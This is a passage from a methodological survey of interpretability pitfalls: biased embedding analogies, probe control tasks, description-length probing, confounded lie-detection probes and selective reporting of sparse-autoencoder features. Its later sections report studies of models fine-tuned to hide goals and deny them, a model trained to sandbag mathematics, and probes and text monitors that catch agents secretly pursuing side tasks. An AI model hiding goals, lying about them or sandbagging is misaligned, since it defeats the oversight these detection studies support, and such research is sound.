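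They conclude that "homemaker" appears because it resembles "computer programmer", not because of gender bias. The experiment does not quite establish this, because it shows why the answer is a neighbour of "computer programmer" but not why "homemaker" ranks above the other neighbours. One could check by searching again from "computer programmer" without adding any offset, as Linzen did for the standard test set. If "homemaker" still came first, gender would have played no part.

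Many of these questions also have no agreed unbiased answer. "He is to actor as she is to what?" does have an expected answer, "actress". For the doctor question, the natural unbiased answer is "doctor", and Nissim and colleagues argue against asking it of a solver that cannot give that answer.

### Choosing which answer to report

Manzini, Yao Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the work on gender to race and religion, using embeddings trained on Reddit posts. The analogy in their title came from a mistake. They meant to ask "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to what?", but their code computed "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?" "Police" was therefore an answer for "black", not for "Caucasian" as in the title. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the error with them.

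The mistake served as an accidental control. A query pointing the wrong way should not have supported the hypothesis, but Manzini and colleagues still found suitable examples because they chose them from a list of high-ranked answers. If a reader would see 5 per cent of the words near any query as prejudiced, the top answer has a 5 per cent chance of looking prejudiced, but the chance that at least one of the top ten does is about 40 per cent, assuming the answers are independent.

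Manzini and colleagues corrected the direction in a second version of their paper and changed the list of analogies in a third. Nissim and colleagues averaged each reported word's rank across that paper's five sets of embeddings, which differed only in their random seeds. They allowed the question's own words as answers, so a word with a rank of 2 can be the top answer under the rule that excludes those words.

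| Version | Query | Reported answer | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Caucasian is to lawful as black is to | criminal | 2.0 |
| Second | Asian is to yuppie as Caucasian is to | hillbilly | 5.0 |
| Second | Black is to killer as Asian is to | engineer | 5.2 |
| Second | Jew is to liberal as Christian is to | conservative | 2.0 |
| Second | Jew is to journalist as Muslim is to | terrorist | 1.6 |
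| Second | Muslim is to regressive as Christian is to | conservative | 9.2 |
| Third | Black is to homeless as Caucasian is to | servicemen | 211.6 |
| Third | Caucasian is to hillbilly as Asian is to | suburban | 60.6 |
| Third | Asian is to laborer as black is to | landowner | 3.0 |
| Third | Jew is to greedy as Muslim is to | powerless | 8.8 |
| Third | Christian is to familial as Muslim is to | warzone | 7,172 |
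| Third | Muslim is to uneducated as Christian is to | intellectually | 16.6 |

Three of the six answers in the second version rank at or near the top, including "criminal" and "terrorist", the most disturbing of the set. Selective reporting does not explain those, although the choice of "lawful" and "journalist" as starting words might. The other three rank lower in the top ten. In the third version, four of the six rank outside the top ten on average. For the query that supposedly leads to "warzone", the five best answers were "familial", "domestic", "marital", "bilateral" and "mutual".

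Probably no one read down to the 7,172nd word. The paper does not make clear which algorithm produced its analogies, and the ranks given here come from the usual method, which matched the published answers most closely. Nissim and colleagues could not reproduce the four answers with any of the three algorithms they tried. The answers may have come from some other procedure. The paper shows only one word per query, so readers cannot tell whether that word ranked 2nd or 7,172nd. Nissim and colleagues ask anyone who reports the nth answer to also report the answers ranked above it.

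### A formula that picks both words

For their main experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a formula that does not require anyone to choose "doctor" or "lovely" as a starting point. It takes only a pair such as "she" and "he", and scores every pair of words x and y in the vocabulary:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x is parallel to the step from "he" to "she". They set the threshold δ to 1, which discards pairs more than 1 apart. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two words is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so only pairs with cos(x, y) of at least 0.5 remain.

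Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the threshold in an appendix. Without a limit on the distance between x and y, the best y in "he is to x as she is to y" is "her" for most words x, because "her" is so much more feminine than those words. The appendix also states that the usual method excludes x as an answer.

Ten US crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of them called the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as "queen" and "king", and stereotyped in 29, such as "sewing" and "carpentry". Since no one picked the starting words, this is better evidence than a single striking query. But the homemaker analogy in the paper's title did not come from this formula. Nissim and colleagues trace it to the usual method.

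In place of the choice of starting word, the formula brings in two settings. One is δ. The other is the size of the vocabulary, which Bolukbasi and colleagues limited to the 50,000 most frequent entries and then filtered to 26,377, without giving a reason for the cutoff. To test both settings, Nissim and colleagues fixed one word of the pair as "doctor" and asked for the word that is to "woman" as "doctor" is to "man":

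| Threshold | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words | All 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| δ = 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| δ = 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| δ = 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |
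| δ = 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |

The original settings, 50,000 words and a threshold of 1, give "midwife". Tightening the threshold to 0.8, which requires a cosine of at least 0.68, gives "doctors". Doubling the vocabulary gives "gynecologist", which is the 51,839th most frequent word and so falls just outside the original vocabulary. "Computer programmer" is the 57,255th, so the formula, as Bolukbasi and colleagues ran it, could not have produced the analogy in their title.

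The formula also has a built-in exclusion rule. If x and y are both "doctor", their difference is zero and has no direction, so the pair scores 0. Removing the explicit ban on the question's words therefore changes almost nothing. The answer is "doctor" only at thresholds of 0.5 or less, presumably because no other word is close enough to qualify. At 1.5 or more, the answer is "she", much as one would expect from the appendix.

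### Evidence without analogies

Nissim and colleagues say explicitly that they do not deny that embeddings encode human biases. They object only to measuring those biases with analogies. Neither Bolukbasi's team nor Manzini's appears to have published a separate reply, though Nissim and colleagues thank members of both teams for discussing the criticism with them.

The evidence they point to includes a 2017 paper in *Science* by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan. It introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on a psychological test of people's unconscious associations. The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, with two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for careers and for family. Each target word w gets an association score:

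s(w) = average cosine with the words in A − average cosine with the words in B

The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all target words. A permutation test then reshuffles the target words between X and Y and counts how often a difference as large arises by chance. The test never searches a vocabulary for an answer, so it needs no exclusion rule or distance threshold and produces no ranked list to pick from.

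Caliskan and colleagues found that male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) recounts that they also compared the gender associations of occupation words with labour statistics and found a correlation. This comparison is especially useful because the labour statistics come from outside the embeddings and could have contradicted them.

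Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, call gender-stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and measure what remains after an attempt to remove gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had deleted the gender direction from every word that is not gendered by definition, which cut the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 from 19 to 6 per cent. Judged by analogies, most of the bias was gone. Gonen and Goldberg ran three other checks on the same altered embeddings:

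- They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original measure and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original genders 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the alteration.
- They trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent before.
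- They repeated three of Caliskan's association tests with male and female names. The p-values were 0 for career and family words, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts.

The p-value of 0 should be about 0.00008, because the real split is one of 12,870 ways to divide sixteen target words into two groups of eight. The last result would not be significant after correcting for three tests. The other results are strong, and they show that analogies can understate bias as well as exaggerate it. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". However, the accuracies apply only to words that Gonen and Goldberg selected for being the most strongly gendered, and the labels come from the embeddings themselves.

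Human judgement provides an independent check. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers which occupations were stereotypically male or female, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "she" and "he" in the embedding. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generated association tests automatically, without researchers choosing the words, and crowd workers judged the results largely consistent with human stereotypes.

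Association tests also involve hidden choices, such as dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation. The resulting effect size depends on how cleanly the groups separate, and can be large even when the associations are tiny. If every male name scored 0.01 and every female name −0.01, the effect size would be 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, the highest possible value. Scores of 0.3 and −0.3 would also give 2. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

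The choice of words also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with a one-pair version of the association measure, trying ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the professions leaned toward the same gender with all ten pairs. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female. Caliskan's test averages over about eight words on each side, which should make the scores more stable, but the permutation test cannot show whether a different list would have given the same result. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) tried much longer lists of emotional words and again found European-American names closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, but it found no clear difference between male and female names.

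## Probe accuracy, control tasks and confounded labels

Unlike an analogy solver, a probe learns from labelled examples, so it can also score well by memorizing each word's label. Suppose a researcher uses a probe to test whether a network's vectors represent parts of speech. If the probe can identify each word from its vector, it can learn from the labels that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun. It could then tag most text correctly even if the network never grouped nouns together.

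Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high probe accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. They note that if a representation loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

### Building a control task

Their solution was to give the same kind of probe a second task that it can solve only by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they built this control task as follows:

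1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. Common tags come up more often, so the mix of labels resembles the real one.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag it drew, whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew "past-tense verb", every "dog" in the training and test data now has that label.
4. Train a probe on these labels and test it on sentences kept out of training.

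Nothing about dogs or nouns helps the probe here, so it has to learn the list word by word. It can only guess at words that first appear in the test set. If 3 per cent of test words are new and guessing the most common tag is right for 13 per cent of them, a probe that has memorised the whole list scores 97.4 per cent.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A selective probe does well with the real tags and badly with the random ones. Selectivity indicates how easily the probe could have memorised the tags, but it doesn't measure how much of the real score came from memorising, because similar words share real tags and a probe can exploit that.

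### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads sentences in both directions. They trained the probes on nearly 40,000 hand-tagged sentences and compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass the vector through one or two hidden layers before classifying it. The results below are for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
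|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Linear | Restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two default probes differ by 0.1 points in accuracy but by 21.5 points in selectivity. The probe with a hidden layer learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech.

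Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Selectivity fell slightly for the probe with one hidden layer, and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Probes with hundreds of hidden units were common, but most of that capacity was unnecessary for this task.

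Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Each distinct word drew one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. With one hidden layer the scores were 92.3 and 93.0 per cent, so selectivity was −0.7, and with two they were 93.9 and 92.0, or 1.9. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its running text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for two hidden layers, which the table lists under dropout.)

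Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe tagged words with 97.2 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6 from its second, and earlier studies had found the same order. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which is easier there. The suggestion is plausible, but the results do not show that the second layer represents parts of speech better, because its selectivity was higher only because accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2 per cent on the first layer to 65.2 on the second.

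### Random labels still depend on the representation

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. If so, a probe should learn random tags equally well from any representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by training three kinds of probe on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. One kind, prompting, places trainable vectors before the sentence and has the model itself produce the tag.

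| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

Every probe was less accurate on random tags when the model's weights were random, so this accuracy also depends on the representation. The probe has to memorise which tag goes with each word, but it can use those pairings only if it can identify the words from their vectors.

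The two controls also give conflicting results for prompting, which has the lowest selectivity but does worst on a model with random weights. Prompting scored only 13.1 per cent on that model with real tags, barely above the 12.6 per cent from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting learns little on its own. Control accuracy is best understood as how much a probe and a representation can memorise together. A difference in selectivity between two layers may therefore reflect how well each preserves word identity, as it seems to in ELMo.

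### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be weak. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T, such as part of speech, and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For English words in the data, H(T) was 3.61 bits. A probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits, so the representation supplied at least 3.38 bits. In expectation, a probe can overestimate the remaining uncertainty but not underestimate it, so the best probe gives the closest estimate and weakening it makes the estimate worse. On this definition, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation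 encoding it.

They also object to random tags. A control task gives "love" a single tag, but in English the word can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solver for such a task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which has one vector per word regardless of context, so any advantage for BERT should come from the rest of the sentence. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT led in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8 per cent of the total uncertainty. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind because the probes had limited training data. A BERT vector in principle determines which word it represents, so it cannot contain less information than the fastText vector for that word. BERT led in all eleven languages at labelling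 grammatical dependencies, where context matters more, but by no more than about 12 per cent.

These comparisons are useful even if one rejects the theory. They show that knowing the word removes most of the uncertainty about its part of speech, which makes a tagging accuracy of 97 per cent much less impressive.

Under this theory, if no two sentences produce the same vectors, a sentence's vectors contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. An encrypted copy of the sentence would too. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the representation. They urge researchers to define how easy information is to extract. Their argument defeats claims that a representation "contains" a property, but people who prefer simple probes usually care about ease of extraction, and a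 control is still helpful for that question.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. It recommends using a control rather than relying on the probe's raw error.

### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of how difficult it is for a probe to predict labels from representations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every label. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the representations, a short message is enough.

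In the online coding version, Alice sends Bob the labels in blocks. Bob has no probe for the first block, so each label in it takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. After each block, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 binary labels to send and sends the first 100 at one bit each. If a probe trained on these gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If the labels are arbitrary and every new block brings new words, the probe still gives each label a probability of 0.5, so each takes one bit and the total is 1,000 bits. A probe trained on all 1,000 labels might reach the same final accuracy in both cases, but the code lengths differ because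 they also reflect how many examples the probe needed to get there.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
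| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the real and random tasks differed by less than 6 points in accuracy, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results, with 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the random one. Accuracy barely reflected this difference because the probe had enough data and capacity to learn both tasks.

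At layer 0, the probe did better on random tags than on real ones, giving a selectivity of −2.6. The vectors at this layer identify each word but contain no information about the rest of the sentence. That is ideal for the control task, where every word has one fixed tag, but a handicap for words like "love", whose real tag depends on context. Even so, the real tags have a shorter code than the random ones.

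Code length does not settle which ELMo layer is best. Layer 1 has higher accuracy and a shorter code length for real tags, but layer 2 has higher selectivity and a higher ratio of random-tag to real-tag code length (6.2 against 5.4). Voita and Titov found code length stable across ten probe settings, which removes one hidden choice, but researchers must still choose whether to compare results with the control by subtraction, by division or not at all.

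### Matching the control to the shortcut

Assigning random tags to words tests whether a probe can memorise words, but other probes have other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the vectors that language models compute while writing a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. They copied each vector into a second run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run then gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 reasoning tasks and tested them only on questions the probes had not seen.

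They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

A probe might use position as a shortcut, because vectors from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. Suppose 40 of 100 early vectors recover it and only 10 of 100 late ones do. A probe that ranks every early vector above every late one, using no other information, has an AUROC of 0.70. A control task that assigns random labels to words would not expose this shortcut.

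Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls based on position. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying a vector's position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so a probe can learn only each position's true success rate. In the example with early and late vectors, the probe would score 0.70 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

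| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity (origin) | Selectivity (within position) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

Position alone gives an AUROC of only about 0.55, so it explains little of the result. The Qwen probe clearly failed on questions about causal judgement, though this is not visible in the average. It scored 0.524 on them, slightly worse than its origin control.

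Neither control preserves each question's success rate. If most vectors from easy questions recover the answer, a probe could score well and beat both controls by detecting easy questions. Shuffling labels only among vectors from the same question, or computing AUROC separately for each question, would test for this.

### When two labels coincide

Control tasks detect probes that can fit arbitrary labels, but they miss a probe that has learned a simple feature correlated with the intended label. This is a serious problem for lie-detection probes, because in honest text the truth and what the model is about to say are the same.

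Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The second is 3 if the model is about to say yes and −3 if it is about to say no. A researcher trains a linear probe for truth on honest answers only. Training usually penalises large weights, so the probe gives more weight to the larger input and learns to add the first number to three times the second. The researcher reads a positive score as a prediction that the true answer is yes.

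| Stage | True answer | What the model will say | Representation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | yes | yes | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Training | no | no | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Test | yes | no | (1, −3) | −8 |
| Test | no | yes | (−1, 3) | 8 |

The probe classifies every honest answer correctly and every lie incorrectly. Someone who saw only the test score might conclude that a model stops representing the truth when it lies, although the first number holds the truth throughout. A control task would not reveal the problem, because a probe with two weights can memorise almost nothing and would be highly selective. Holding out more honest answers would not reveal it either. Adding lies to the training data would help, because a probe that gives the second number most of the weight cannot fit all four rows.

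Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created this situation in real language models. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore always equal for allies, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and always opposite for rivals. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by reading which letter comes next.

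Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing this game, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. On those trials the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposite, so the same probe necessarily scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth, which shows that the truth was still readable. But this probe also had about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

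Training a probe on data where two labels coincide does not always reverse it. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and on these models the probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969. The training data do not determine which label the probe will follow, and its behaviour on new data depends on the model.

A related default is to retrain the probe for every condition. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on ally trials for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which made it look as if some wordings had hidden the truth. A fixed probe, trained only on another wording, ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on ally trials. Fixed probes can also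 fail. When Jayabahu applied one to a different version of the task, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while a retrained probe reached 1.000.

The prompt states the bit, so a probe with a perfect score may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe on Gemma-2-9B could read a stated bit by layer 4, but with the computed bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This suggests that the probe can also find a bit the model has computed. However, the model lied less consistently in that version, and Jayabahu did not reproduce the near-zero score with it.

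These scores do not show that the model uses the bit. Researchers often test whether it does by deleting the direction a probe relies on and checking whether the model gets worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this deletion leaves the information in place. In one small network, a probe scored 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe scored 0.988 after it. To test whether two larger pretrained models needed the information, Jiang had to delete directions repeatedly until linear probes failed. The models then lost 71 and 89 per cent of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3 per cent when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

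### Lie detectors and what they track

The same ambiguity affects published lie detectors, which use richer data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three language models. Half were correct answers the models gave as the ordinary assistant, and half were false answers they gave while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A "lie" here means a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant says, even if the character believes it.

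In this first test, a probe could succeed without examining the answer at all, because every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character and every true one followed the assistant's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran a second test that placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built three datasets in which truth runs opposite to something it usually accompanies:

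- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to assert it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the false answer obeys while the true one does not. For 7 + 6, the choices are "[11]" and "(13)".

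The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the newly proposed probe, three of the earlier probes, and an adapted version of a fourth (first row).

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
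| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The four older probes look almost equally good with separate prompts, but two of them fall below chance with the same prompt. This is because those two were trained on examples in which an instruction to be honest or deceptive revealed the label. The other two held steady because the prompts in their training examples revealed nothing about the label. However, both still ranked answers almost backwards on the compliance test, so they seem to have learned partly to recognise whether the model was following instructions.

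The new probe is also linear. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. In these questions, the false answer is both the compliant and the likely one. Because the training data target those confounders, the probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with character prompts is better evidence, because its training included no role-play. It scored at least 0.900 in both persona tests on all three models.

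Passing these tests does not rule out other confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three confounder datasets but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

The wording of the test statements also affects how well probes perform. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order and translated them. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on short, clean statements and got worse as the text became less familiar to the model. The researchers trained new probes on the altered text, so the decline is not just a failure to transfer between styles. Some of it may come from alterations that made statements harder to understand.

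They also asked the model directly whether each statement was true and used the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This method started as high as a linear probe but declined faster, with a standardised slope of −0.64 against the probe's −0.43. Probes kept some advantage over the model's own answers, but a score on tidy encyclopedia-style sentences overstates what to expect elsewhere.

### Text-only and self-report baselines

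A probe needs access to a model's internals, so its score should be compared with the scores of methods that don't. One is a text-only monitor, a language model that reads the transcript and judges whether it contains a lie. Another is self-report, which involves asking the model whether it was truthful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, made both comparisons. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a lie that contradicts something established earlier or a well-known fact, and trained probes on up to about 153,000 of them. Anyone can label these lies from the text. They then tested the probes on lies that no one could identify from the text.

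The main test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. When two of these models deny the same goal and only one of them has it, the transcripts look alike, so a text-only monitor has no basis for telling which denial is false. The probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Since the denials came from different models, some of that separation could reflect a general difference between the models. A further test avoided this problem by comparing each model's denials of its real goal with its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

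These are strong results for probes that never saw a hidden goal in training, but self-report did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models against 0.908 for the probe. The models' internal states do distinguish these lies from honest denials, but so do their output probabilities when they are asked a follow-up question.

The pattern was similar when Hollinsworth and colleagues used a hint to push models away from multiple-choice answers they had given ten times out of ten. In the Qwen3.5 family, the probe and self-report were both close to perfect from 9 billion parameters up, and the probe was ahead on the smallest model. On politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A judge model without the same censorship supplied those labels from the text, so only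 a monitor that shared the censorship would have missed the lies.

Probes had a clearer lead in catching AI agents that secretly pursued a side task. On one benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text-only monitor 0.977. The advantage was more obvious when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of innocent steps. There, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text-only monitor did. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not let the text-only monitors read the agents' reasoning, because they expect future models to reveal less in it. That choice is defensible, but a monitor that could read the reasoning would be harder to beat.

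The probe's failures are difficult to interpret. One model promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users, in which case it isn't lying. They offer a similar explanation for the model that scored 0.63, which other researchers had trained to underperform at mathematics. If a flagged denial counts as a detected lie and a missed one as a sincere mistake, no result could count against the probe. They did test the explanation for the mathematics model, by adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation. The AUROC rose to 0.93, as expected if the model had previously lacked the belief.

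## Choosing which features and examples to show

A probe's accuracy covers every example in its test set. Sparse autoencoders rarely get such a complete check, because one SAE can have a million latents, and each may be active on thousands of texts. Papers therefore show a few latents with a few texts each. Cherry-picking means choosing what to show because it supports the claim and then presenting it as typical, much as someone might pick one striking analogy answer from a ranked list. With SAEs, researchers choose:

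- which latents to show
- which texts to illustrate them with
- which latents to drop before calculating a percentage

Dropped latents are the hardest to notice, because they appear in neither the examples nor the percentage.

### Latents missing from the denominator

Suppose a team draws 100 latents at random from an SAE, filters out 60 because they are rarely or never active, and finds a clear meaning in 30 of the remaining 40. It reports that 75 per cent of latents are interpretable, but it has found a meaning for only 30 per cent of the latents it drew. Nobody inspected the 60 it filtered out, so the true share of the 100 could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the 60 has a clear meaning, to 90 per cent, if they all do. If none of the 60 is ever active, they have no meaning to find, and the share is exactly 30 per cent.

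Either figure can be right, depending on the claim. The 75 per cent figure covers the latents a researcher is likely to encounter when studying the model on ordinary text, while the 30 per cent figure covers the whole SAE, including the capacity wasted in training.

*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, a 2024 post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, reports that 76 per cent of the first 50 latents in their SAE were active on at least some inputs, and that the researchers considered 82 per cent of those interpretable. Readers need both percentages to work out that about 31 of the 38 active latents, or 62 per cent of all 50, were considered interpretable.

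In the team's later paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues rated 30 random live latents from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and judged 80 per cent interpretable on average. An appendix explains that the denominator excludes dead latents, meaning those that never activated in 100,000 inputs. Calculating the interpretable share of all latents would also require the number of dead ones.

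### Why the strongest activations mislead

To interpret a latent, or a neuron in the model, researchers usually look at the texts on which it is most active. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 texts, of which the 50 with the strongest activations are about coffee and the other 950 have nothing in common. A display of the top 20 would show only texts about coffee, although they make up 5 per cent of the 1,000.

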